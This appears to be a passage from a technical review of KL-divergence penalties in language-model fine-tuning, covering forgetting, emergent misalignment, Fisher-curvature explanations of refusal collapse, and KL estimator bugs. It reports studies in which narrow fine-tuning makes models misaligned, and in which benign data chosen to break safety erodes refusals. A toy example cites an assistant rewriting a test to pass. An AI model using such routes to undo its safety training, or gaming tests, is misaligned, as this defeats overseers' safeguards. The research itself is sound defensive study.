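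The overall correlation was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27 per cent of the variation. Mixing tasks whose answers differ in length probably weakens the correlation. Still, to use a KL figure as a safety margin, a developer needs to know what a given number of nats means on a new task, and these results don't provide a scale that applies across tasks.

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation for why on-policy data helps. They model a policy as a probability curve with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training spreads probability to cover the target and takes some from the old peak. Reinforcement learning moves the new peak toward the target and leaves the old one almost intact. But if the policy starts with only one peak, reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than supervised training. It also causes forgetting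 when the target is far away. The simulation uses one-dimensional curves, so it illustrates a possible mechanism but doesn't show that language models work this way.

### Whether KL causes the forgetting

KL and forgetting could be correlated even if neither caused the other. A higher learning rate, for instance, changes the parameters more, which could increase the KL on the new task and separately damage old skills. The KL would then be a good measure of how much training had changed the parameters, but lowering it without limiting those changes might not reduce forgetting.

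The oracle labelling is better evidence than the correlation, because Shenfeld and colleagues chose labels to keep the KL small and forgetting fell. But labels that agree with what a network already does also leave it with smaller errors to correct, so the experiment changed more than the KL. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why a larger shift on the new task disrupts older knowledge.

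If a smaller KL on the new task protects old skills, adding a KL penalty should reduce forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' experiments it mostly didn't, though reinforcement learning without the penalty caused so little forgetting that there was not much to prevent.

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting of earlier tasks. Its KL penalty did not reduce the forgetting, and it slowed learning of the new tasks. The researchers argue that earlier studies used benchmarks the models may have seen in pretraining, or too narrow a range of tasks.

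Their explanation is that the penalty measures drift on the wrong prompts. They prove that if rewards on an old task span a range B and responses have at most H tokens, the average reward on that task can change by no more than

B · √( H · K / 2 ),

where K is the average KL per token from the old policy to the new one, measured on the old task's prompts and on text that the old policy wrote. With rewards from 0 to 1 and 100-token responses, a K of 0.0002 nats limits the change to 10 percentage points. At 0.02 nats the bound reaches 1 and says nothing. The KL on the new task can stand in for K only when the two tasks are similar.

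Developers often no longer have the old prompts, so Luo and colleagues replace the Fisher entries in the approximation to K with a cruder measure, how far each parameter moved while the model learned earlier tasks. They penalised further changes to the parameters that had moved most, which reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tried. The substitution assumes that the earlier tasks are usually sensitive to the parameters that moved far.

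Forgetting also varies in ways that a model's size doesn't predict. *CFA* (2026) reports that when a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model learned navigation by ordinary reinforcement learning, its worst drop on any other benchmark was about 1 to 2 per cent. When the same model learned a medical task or a puzzle, its worst drops were between 25 and 39 per cent. A smaller and a larger version of the model both forgot far more after learning navigation.

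### Emergent misalignment

Forgetting makes a model worse at things it could do before. Fine-tuning on a narrow bad task can also make a model behave badly in areas unrelated to the training data, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, in some cases suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question about life. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, in which a model only becomes more willing to comply with harmful requests.

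Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents misalignment from spreading beyond the training task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of 5,400 subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. The penalty was 0.1 times the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original, computed on the same harmful training data.

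The test for general misalignment used 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training topics. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The same scoring on unseen questions from each training topic measured how well the model had learned the narrow task.

| Training data | General misalignment, no penalty | General misalignment, KL penalty | Narrow misalignment, no penalty | Narrow misalignment, KL penalty |
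|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90 per cent on every dataset, although it measured drift only on the narrow data. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it lowered general misalignment after training on legal data from 40.8 to 5.8 per cent. In this case, keeping the model close to the reference on the training prompts also kept it close on other prompts. Supervised training on harmful answers moves a model far from its usual behaviour, so a penalty has more drift to restrain here than in reinforcement learning, where forgetting is often already small.

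Each figure comes from a single training run. A second run with the same legal data and penalty gave 3.0 per cent instead of 2.2. This difference is much smaller than the effect of the penalty, but large enough to matter when comparing defences that perform almost equally well.

Part of the KL penalty's benefit comes from the model learning less from the training data. The penalty also reduced misalignment on the training topic, by 31 per cent for medicine and 62 per cent for law. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that broad misalignment generally rises as a model fits the narrow data more closely, so anything that slows the fitting will appear to protect against it. But a weaker penalty on the medical data was more selective. At a strength of 0.03, it cut general misalignment from 19.8 to 10.3 per cent while narrow misalignment stayed at about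 52 per cent. At 0.3, general misalignment disappeared and narrow misalignment fell to 6.6 per cent.

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing in 5 per cent ordinary question-and-answer data rather than adding a penalty. The data was chosen because misaligned models gave the answers much lower probability than the aligned model did. With medical training, this cut general misalignment to 1.5 per cent and left narrow misalignment at 52.4 per cent. The extra examples train the model directly on prompts outside the narrow task, whereas the KL penalty is applied only to prompts from that task. But 10.6 per cent of the model's answers were incoherent, compared with 0.5 per cent under the KL penalty.

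These measurements call for some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that rates of emergent misalignment change substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers. A cutoff at 30 can also turn a modest shift in scores into a large fall in the percentage of answers counted as misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of the effect.

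### What the penalty keeps a model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the symbols change meaning, to test how much a KL penalty hinders useful learning. On the first altered level, "+" means multiply and "×" means add. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 per cent accuracy on this level, but with the KL penalty accuracy stayed at its starting value of zero. Two further levels with more swaps gave the same result. When the symbols kept their usual meaning, the penalised model scored 48 per cent and the ordinary one scored 37 per cent.

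The size of the penalty doesn't fully explain the failure. Even if the original model gave the right answer only once in a million times, minimising the usual supervised loss plus 0.1 × KL(policy ‖ original model) would lead to a policy that gives the right answer about 68 per cent of the time. Training may have stopped well short of that policy, or the code may have given the KL more weight than the formula suggests.

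The penalty did not lower the score on a more realistic unfamiliar task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored zero, ordinary fine-tuning 41.6 per cent and fine-tuning with the penalty 44.6 per cent. These are also single runs, though five repeats of ordinary fine-tuning varied by less than a point on average. Perhaps the original model already gave the right Faroese answers a reasonable probability and mainly had to learn the expected form, whereas swapped symbols contradict something it had learned strongly.

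In a small reinforcement-learning experiment on school mathematics, with three runs per setting, the model's accuracy rose from 66.3 per cent before training to 90.7 per cent after training without a KL penalty. With the penalty, accuracy after training was 87.7 per cent at β = 0.1 and 61.3 per cent at β = 1, the latter lower than before training. A developer who offers fine-tuning to customers would have to choose one penalty strength without knowing what kind of task each customer will bring.

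### After the penalty is gone

The protection a KL penalty provides may not last once the penalty is removed. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment spread again after very little further training without it. Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution and takes smaller parameter changes than misalignment confined to one topic, so ordinary training drifts toward it when the penalty is gone.

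Zhang and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules while training a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. None produced a model that fitted the advice equally well and behaved clearly better outside that task.

A small KL at the end of training therefore describes how the model behaves now, but gives little idea of how much more training it would take to change that behaviour. This matters most for models that other people will fine-tune, since the original developer can't make them keep the KL penalty.

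### Training for the whole neighbourhood

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a safety-trained model. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a range of learning rates and training lengths. Most runs stayed within a KL divergence of 0.3 nats per token from the safety-trained model, but the safety reward still fell as the KL grew, with larger models losing less of it.

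The models' helpfulness collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token, which is 60 nats for a 200-token answer. Most of the 48 further runs with Mistral fell between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token.

Their proposal is to prepare the model before anyone else fine-tunes it. Their method, FRPO, maximises the lowest average reward that any policy within a given KL of the model could have. The worst such policy has a familiar form,

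Q(y) ∝ π(y) · exp( −r(y)/λ ),

which is the KL-regularised optimum with the sign of the reward reversed. A smaller λ corresponds to a larger neighbourhood. Training then maximises

−λ · log E[ exp( −r/λ ) ],

less the usual KL penalty toward the original reference. When λ is large, this is roughly the average reward minus its variance divided by 2λ, so the method favours policies whose answers are consistently good.

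Suppose two models both earn an average reward of 0.9. The first earns 0.9 on every answer, while the second earns 1 on 90 per cent of its answers and 0 on the rest. At λ = 0.2 the first still scores 0.9 but the second scores only 0.45, because a policy about 2 nats away from the second could fail 94 per cent of the time just by giving its zero-reward answers more often.

Models trained with FRPO refused more harmful requests after later fine-tuning than models trained with GRPO, and they learned the new tasks about as well. The method also helped outside safety. After fine-tuning on code, a model trained on mathematics with GRPO fell from 73.0 to 42.3 per cent on a mathematics test, while the best FRPO version fell from 73.0 to 64.5 per cent, with almost identical coding scores. Two models can thus drift by similar amounts but keep very different shares of what they had learned, depending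 on their earlier training.

The theoretical guarantee covers much less than the experiments do. It holds only within a neighbourhood where the average KL on the prompts used in safety training is bounded, so a small KL on mathematics problems doesn't show that a fine-tuned model is inside it. The formula for choosing λ also requires the KL of a whole response, but Sabbaghi and colleagues use their per-token figures of 0.02 to 0.3 nats. Given the spread of rewards they report, their preferred λ of 0.2 corresponds to a neighbourhood of about 0.06 nats per response, and most of their fine-tuned models were probably far outside it.

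## Fisher measurements of refusal behaviour in language models

The Fisher matrix is an average over prompts, so a model has a different one for each set of prompts. A parameter change that barely moves the policy on the training prompts can move it far on harmful requests. Two studies from 2026 use Fisher matrices computed on safety data to explain why models stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples.

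### Short on one set of prompts, long on another

Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v. On coding prompts it chooses between two equally likely answers, and on harmful requests it refuses with probability 0.9. Raising u by 1 shifts the log-odds between the coding answers by 2 and has no effect on refusals. Raising v by 1 shifts the coding log-odds by only 0.04 but lowers the log-odds of refusing by 5. For a choice between two outcomes, a parameter's diagonal Fisher entry is p(1 − p) times the square of the log-odds shift, where p is the probability of one of the outcomes.

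| Parameter | Fisher entry on coding prompts | Fisher entry on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.25 × 2² = 1 | 0 |
| v | 0.25 × 0.04² = 0.0004 | 0.09 × 5² = 2.25 |

Moving v by 0.2 produces only 0.000008 nats of KL on coding prompts but lowers the refusal rate from 90 to 77 per cent. A limit of 0.02 nats on coding prompts would allow u alone to move by 0.2, or v alone to move by 10. Moving v by 10 would end refusals.

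Real networks may not separate behaviours this cleanly. When Kaczér and colleagues applied a KL penalty on narrow harmful data, misalignment on unrelated questions also fell. The penalty must have restrained directions that both kinds of prompt share there.

### How training could bend toward sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, treat a safety behaviour, such as refusal, as a skill with its own prompts and ideal responses. They score a model by the average log-probability it gives to those responses, and they assume that the starting model already gives every response its ideal probability. The score lost in fine-tuning is then the average of log π₀(y) − log π(y) over the starting model's responses, which is KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the skill's prompts. The usual penalty is KL(π ‖ π₀), but the two are nearly equal for small changes.

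The assumption matters because it removes first-order effects. Suppose the ideal in the example is to refuse every harmful request. Moving v by 0.2 lowers the log-probability of refusing by 0.16, nearly three times the KL of 0.059, and moving v the other way would improve the score. Springer and colleagues also give a weaker assumption, but it still rules out small changes that improve the behaviour to first order.

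For small changes, the loss is about ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, where F is the Fisher matrix on the safety prompts. If only a few directions have high curvature, a random step should almost always have very little component along them. In a model with 3 billion parameters and 100 high-curvature directions, those directions account for an average of one thirty-millionth of a random step's squared length.

Fine-tuning steps aren't random, and Springer and colleagues give three conditions under which training drifts into the sensitive directions:

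- Nearly all the curvature of the safety Fisher matrix lies in a few directions, each with at least a minimum curvature λ.
- The fine-tuning gradient g starts out nearly orthogonal to those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the path into them. If H is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, the part of Hg in the sensitive directions has a size of at least γ, measured with the safety Fisher matrix.

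After continuous gradient descent for a short time t, the parameters have moved by about

−t g + ½ t² H g.

Only the first term avoids the sensitive directions. For example, suppose the fine-tuning loss is −u − uv and both parameters start at zero. At first only u affects the loss, but as u grows, raising v also lowers it. After time t, u is about t and v is about t²/2. The damage to refusals is about ½ × 2.25 × (t²/2)², which is proportional to t⁴. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16, as when it rises from 0.00045 nats at t = 0.2 to 0.0072 nats at t = 0.4. Springer and colleagues suggest that this fourth-power law explains why refusals seem stable at first and then fail suddenly.

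The printed proof has a gap because it allows an error proportional to the cube of the distance moved, and therefore to t³, which is much larger than t⁴ when t is small. The t⁴ law does follow if the first-order movement leaves every probability on the safety prompts unchanged. Those probabilities then change in proportion to t² and the KL in proportion to t⁴, unless the second-order effects cancel. If the initial gradient overlaps even slightly with the sensitive directions, the damage initially grows as t².

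### Testing the overlap

The experiments in the same paper test whether safety curvature is concentrated and whether overlap with it is associated with harmful behaviour. They don't test the fourth-power law, and Springer and colleagues say that calculating the second-order coupling takes too much compute.

The first test used gradients on 100 safe responses from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, to build a compressed Fisher matrix for each block of weights. The eigenvalues, which give the curvature along the matrix's principal directions, fell off steeply. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the sample size guarantees some concentration of curvature, but it doesn't explain the steep fall among those 100.

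They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. A larger model rated the replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
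| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Random instructions | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| School mathematics | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Harmless instructions selected to break safety | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

For each model they computed an overlap score, ΔwᵀFΔw, where Δw is the change in the weights. This is twice the quadratic estimate of the KL on safety data. Under full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for the bad advice and the explicitly harmful answers than for the ordinary benign datasets. It was not clearly higher for the instructions selected to break safety, although these raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. Under LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness.

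The overlap score also grows with the square of the size of the weight change, so a high score may partly mean that training moved the model further in every direction. The score could flag a risky model before anyone tests it on harmful requests, but computing it requires the fine-tuned weights, so it can't flag a risky dataset before training.

The table doesn't fully support the paper's claim that fine-tuning unavoidably reduces safety. With LoRA, Llama's score after training on mathematics or dialogue summaries was 1.10, no worse than before.

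### Following the curvature through training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how safety curvature changes as a model learns to refuse and then loses that behaviour. They started with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and gave some copies extra refusal training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions. For the Fisher measurements, they used 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions paired with correct answers.

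Curvature here is measured as the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues in each block of weights. Before the extra refusal training, the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49 per cent of this curvature for safety and 27 per cent for science knowledge. In the next-to-last layer, the shares were 72 and 22 per cent.

Refusal training then lowered the largest safety eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in one module of the last layer. In a model trained on the science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the corresponding knowledge eigenvalue only 1.2-fold.

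Refusals collapsed at the same time. The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply.

| Model and extra refusal examples | Before fine-tuning | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
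| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Knowledge declined less, though the loss wasn't trivial. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9 to 77.4 per cent for Llama and from 96.1 to 91.4 per cent for Qwen. On MMLU, a broader test of knowledge, the score of the Llama model with the most refusal training fell from 63 to 47 per cent after 100 examples.

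Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on harmless examples chosen because their gradients conflicted least with safety. Unsafe replies still rose to 52 to 71 per cent, compared with 63 to 83 per cent for random examples. This fits Springer and colleagues' view that training can destroy refusals even if it doesn't oppose them at first. But the gradients that conflict least aren't necessarily orthogonal to the sensitive directions, so the experiment doesn't confirm the bending mechanism.

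Training on a small number of refusal examples restored refusals, mostly with little change in general abilities. Starting the reply with an apology also reduced unsafe answers, without further training. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal recognition of harmful requests largely intact and disrupts the late step that turns recognition into a refusal.

Their second piece of evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model at the first word of the reply restored 97 per cent of the original preference for refusing. But only a normalisation and the output matrix come after the final layer, so copying its activations nearly copies the prediction. The result would probably be the same wherever in the network the damage began.

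### Sharp or flat?

Springer and colleagues trace the aligned model's fragility to sharp curvature at the start of fine-tuning. In their theory, a hundredfold drop in curvature should cut the early damage a hundredfold, other things being equal. Guo and colleagues found that extra refusal training lowered curvature by about that much, but these models lost their refusals about as badly as the others.

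Some of the conflict comes from comparing different stages of training. Springer and colleagues measured ordinary instruction-tuned models, which correspond to Guo and colleagues' models before the extra refusal training. Both groups found concentrated curvature at that stage. Concentration and sharpness are also separate properties, since dividing every eigenvalue by 100 would reduce sharpness but leave the largest eigenvalue's share at 49 per cent.

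Guo and colleagues' figures suggest that sharpness alone doesn't predict fragility. If the last layer flattened by the typical hundredfold, an 11.2-fold rise would leave it at about a ninth of its original sharpness. On that assumption, the original Llama model was the sharpest of the three and gave unsafe replies to 6 per cent of harmful requests, while the flattest gave none and the one in between gave 60 per cent. Curvature at the starting point also describes only small changes, and a fall in refusals from 100 to 40 per cent is large.

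### The true Fisher matrix and the empirical one

Both papers define sensitivity with the true Fisher matrix but measure a different quantity. Van de Ven (2025) explains in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* that the true matrix is the gradient of an output's log-probability times that gradient's transpose, averaged over outputs sampled from the model for each prompt and then over the chosen prompts. The "empirical" Fisher matrix replaces the average over sampled outputs with a single fixed target answer for each prompt.

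If a model refuses with probability p, the gradient of its output's log-probability with respect to the refusal logit is 1 − p when the output is a refusal and −p when it isn't. The true Fisher entry is the average squared gradient over the model's own outputs, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). The empirical Fisher entry, with a refusal as the fixed target, is (1 − p)².

| Probability of refusing | True Fisher entry | Empirical Fisher entry |
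|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Training that raises the refusal rate from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the true Fisher entry about ninefold and the empirical Fisher entry a hundredfold. If the rate then falls to 40 per cent, the true entry rises 24-fold and the empirical entry 3,600-fold. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) describe the general problem in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. Once a model fits its training targets almost perfectly, the gradients on those targets vanish and so does the empirical matrix, but the real curvature of the loss generally remains.

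This weakens the evidence that aligned models are flat. Guo and colleagues drew their harmful prompts from the same data they used for refusal training, so the aligned model had already learned to refuse such prompts. Much of the hundredfold flattening may only reflect how well it had learned to refuse, and much of the later sharpening may reflect that it had stopped refusing. The model kept more of its science knowledge, which would also produce a smaller rise in sharpness there. But a change in fit doesn't readily explain why the middle layers kept flattening while the last layer sharpened, so the measurements probably contain some information about where the damage occurred.

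Springer and colleagues' measurements have a related problem because they use fixed responses from a dataset, which the model might rarely write. The gradients partly reflect how much the model's wording differs from the dataset's, so the two papers' curvature figures aren't directly comparable.

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) warns that people often mislabel the empirical matrix as the Fisher, and recommends using the true Fisher whenever possible. Kunstner and colleagues point out that replacing each fixed target with one answer sampled from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher, with no more computation than the empirical matrix needs.

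The empirical matrix can still be useful. Van de Ven trained image classifiers on five tasks in sequence, with a penalty that used the old tasks' Fisher entries to protect important parameters. On the harder benchmark, average accuracy was 84.9 per cent with the exact matrix, 83.3 with the empirical one and 69.5 without the penalty. On the easier benchmark, every version did about equally well, but their best penalty strengths differed by orders of magnitude. An empirical matrix may therefore identify roughly the right parameters but give a misleading measure of the curvature.

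### Adding safety prompts to the penalty

Neither study reports a KL penalty in the fine-tuning that destroyed refusals. Guo and colleagues did use DPO, with β = 0.1, to teach one model to refuse, but they then fine-tuned it without a penalty on 100 harmless examples, which raised its unsafe replies from 0 to 67 per cent. These results show how refusals fail without a penalty to keep the policy near its reference, so they don't establish that refusals fail while the KL stays small.

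The Fisher measurements give a reason to include safety prompts in the KL penalty. On those prompts, the KL closely matches the loss that Springer and colleagues define. Developers would also recompute the KL as the policy changes, so the penalty could respond if the training path bends toward sensitive directions. A single check at the start would miss that bend.

However, how well a limit on average KL protects refusals depends on the mixture of prompts. In the two-parameter example, suppose the average KL may not exceed 0.02 nats and 1 per cent of the prompts are harmful requests. Each of those requests can then have a KL of almost 2 nats, enough to cut the refusal rate from 90 to about 5 per cent. If half the prompts are harmful requests, the rate can't fall below about 80 per cent. A separate penalty on safety prompts, with its own strength, avoids this dilution.

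In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such a penalty together with a second defence, which removes the part of the gradient from a customer's data that conflicts with the gradient of the safety penalty. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on data that was 5 to 25 per cent harmful. Unsafe answers averaged 49.4 per cent after ordinary training and 4.0 per cent with SafeGrad, while accuracy on the customer's task fell from 94.3 to 93.7 per cent. With only ten safety examples, the KL version gave 4.6 per cent unsafe answers, compared with 31.5 per cent for a version trained on written refusals instead. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning. The main tests combine both defences, so they don't show what the penalty would achieve alone.

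*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, gives more direct support. It compared seven ways of using limited alignment data to prevent emergent misalignment and similar failures. A simple KL penalty on the alignment data did better than more sophisticated methods, while just mixing the data into training wasn't enough. But the paper also found a consistent trade-off between alignment and what the model learned. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) suggests a reason: the weight directions that most affect harmful behaviour also affect usefulness, so protecting them can slow useful learning.

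A penalty on safety prompts also covers only the kinds of request that developers think to include. Yi and colleagues drew both their safety examples and their test requests from versions of BeaverTails. Requests in another language, or hidden inside a long coding task, would have their own Fisher matrix, so the KL on them might not be small even if it is small on BeaverTails prompts.

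## How training runs compute, keep or drop the penalty

Training runs cannot compute the sequence KL exactly, because that would require summing over every possible response. Instead, training code estimates it from responses sampled from the policy, then uses the estimate to update the network. Because of errors in this update step, some widely used code has enforced a different penalty from the one in the objective, or none.

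### Estimating KL from samples

The policy generates a response, and the code records the log-probability the policy assigned to each token. The reference model then computes its own log-probability for each of the same tokens. The policy's log-probability minus the reference's, summed over the response, is one sample of the log-ratio. The average over many responses estimates the sequence KL.

Single samples vary a lot, and some are negative. In a 2020 note, John Schulman compared three estimators, which practitioners call k1, k2 and k3. If ρ is the reference's probability for a sampled answer divided by the trained policy's, they are

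k1 = −log ρ,

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²,

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

The table applies them to the coding assistant from the opening example, treating each answer as a single token.

| Answer | Reference | Trained policy | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: try to repair the fault | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: ask for more detail | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.92 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| C: rewrite the test | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
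| Average under the trained policy | | | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The true KL is 0.19 nats, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is too high. The extra term in k3, ρ − 1, averages to zero and cancels much of the noise in k1. But *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that k3 isn't always steadier than k1. If training had cut the probability of answer B to one in a million, k3 would be about 250,000 for a single sample of B.

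*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) develops another estimator, which computes the divergence at each position over all possible next tokens, not just the sampled one. If each of the three answers is written as two tokens, this estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.04.

### A good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Some developers subtract β times the estimate from the reward and treat the result as a fixed score, as InstructGPT did with k1. Others add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does with k3.

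The two places give different gradients because the KL depends on the policy in two ways. The policy's probabilities appear inside the log-ratio, and they also determine how often each answer occurs. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

∇KL = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log π ].

The gradient of the KL penalty has two parts, the average of ∇k and the average of k∇log π. Putting k in the loss gives only the first, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. For k1 = log(π/π_ref), the first part is the average of ∇log π, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. So k1 gives the correct gradient in the reward, but in the loss it applies no penalty on average, however large β is.

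The next table shows the average push that each version gives the three logits in the example, before multiplying by β.

| Version of the penalty | A: repair | B: ask | C: rewrite test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss (correct) | +0.13 | +0.11 | −0.24 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| k3 in the reward | +0.13 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

The k2 estimator is biased, but it gives the correct gradient when used in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that using k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the KL in the opposite order, from the reference to the policy. They consider this a bug and find versions of it in open-source training code and in the pseudocode of well-known papers.

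Penalising the KL divergence in the opposite order gives a different optimal policy, which rewrites the test about twice as often in the earlier example at β = 1. In simulations with 100 possible answers, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with k3 in the loss converges to this kind of optimum.

The difference can be much larger for rare answers. For example, a harmful answer might have a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model and be the only one rewarded, with a reward of 1. With β = 0.1, the intended optimum gives that answer a probability of 2.2 per cent, but the optimum for k3 in the loss gives it 90 per cent. Liu and colleagues explain that the correct gradient weights a sampled answer by log(π/π₀), which keeps growing as the answer becomes more common. With k3 in the loss, the weight is 1 − π₀/π, which never exceeds 1. Training would still have to sample the harmful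 answer before reinforcing it.

The last row of the table shows a stranger failure, in which k3 in the reward makes answer B rarer even though B is already rarer than under the reference. Since k3 is positive whenever an answer's probability has changed in either direction, it lowers B's score each time the policy gives B, and training then makes B less likely. The gradient formula shows that this version minimises KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π₀ ‖ π). The two terms almost cancel near the reference, but their difference falls without limit as the policy's probability of giving an answer approaches zero.

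Many implementations compute a separate loss at each token of a response, which ignores how the choice of one token affects the divergence at later ones. In the two-token version of the example, choosing "edit" leads to a position where the policies differ by another 0.126 nats. A token-by-token loss omits this later difference, so its push against "edit" is about a tenth weaker than it should be.

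### What the errors do in real training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with the k1 or k3 estimator in either the reward or the loss and β values from 0.05 to 1. Training with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, and the stable Qwen runs performed much like training without a penalty. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

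Of the two versions, k1 in the reward gave the better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores showed an average relative gain of 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science. But the same β produces different amounts of drift under the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a correct gradient at a given KL.

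The choice of gradient may matter little while the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at β = 0.001 and found that the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar rewards at a given KL. This agrees with the Fisher expansion, in which forward and reverse KL are equal to second order. They then started with a large KL, training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. Using k3 in a token-by-token loss made little progress, the correct token-level gradient did better, and the full sequence gradient did best.

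Many large runs also generate responses with a slightly older copy of the policy, to keep machines busy. Averaging over these older samples no longer gives an average under the current policy. In the extreme case where all the samples came from the untrained reference, the average of k1 in the example would be −0.16 nats, even though a KL divergence can't be negative. The standard correction weights each sample by its current probability divided by its probability when it was generated. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but omits it from the KL term.

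Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) avoid that weight in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. Their method takes whatever answers are available and minimises the variance of the reward minus β log(π/π₀), a quantity that is constant at the KL-regularised optimum. In a small simulation that used only answers from the reference, the method reached the optimum, while the usual reward gradient combined with the exact KL gradient did not.

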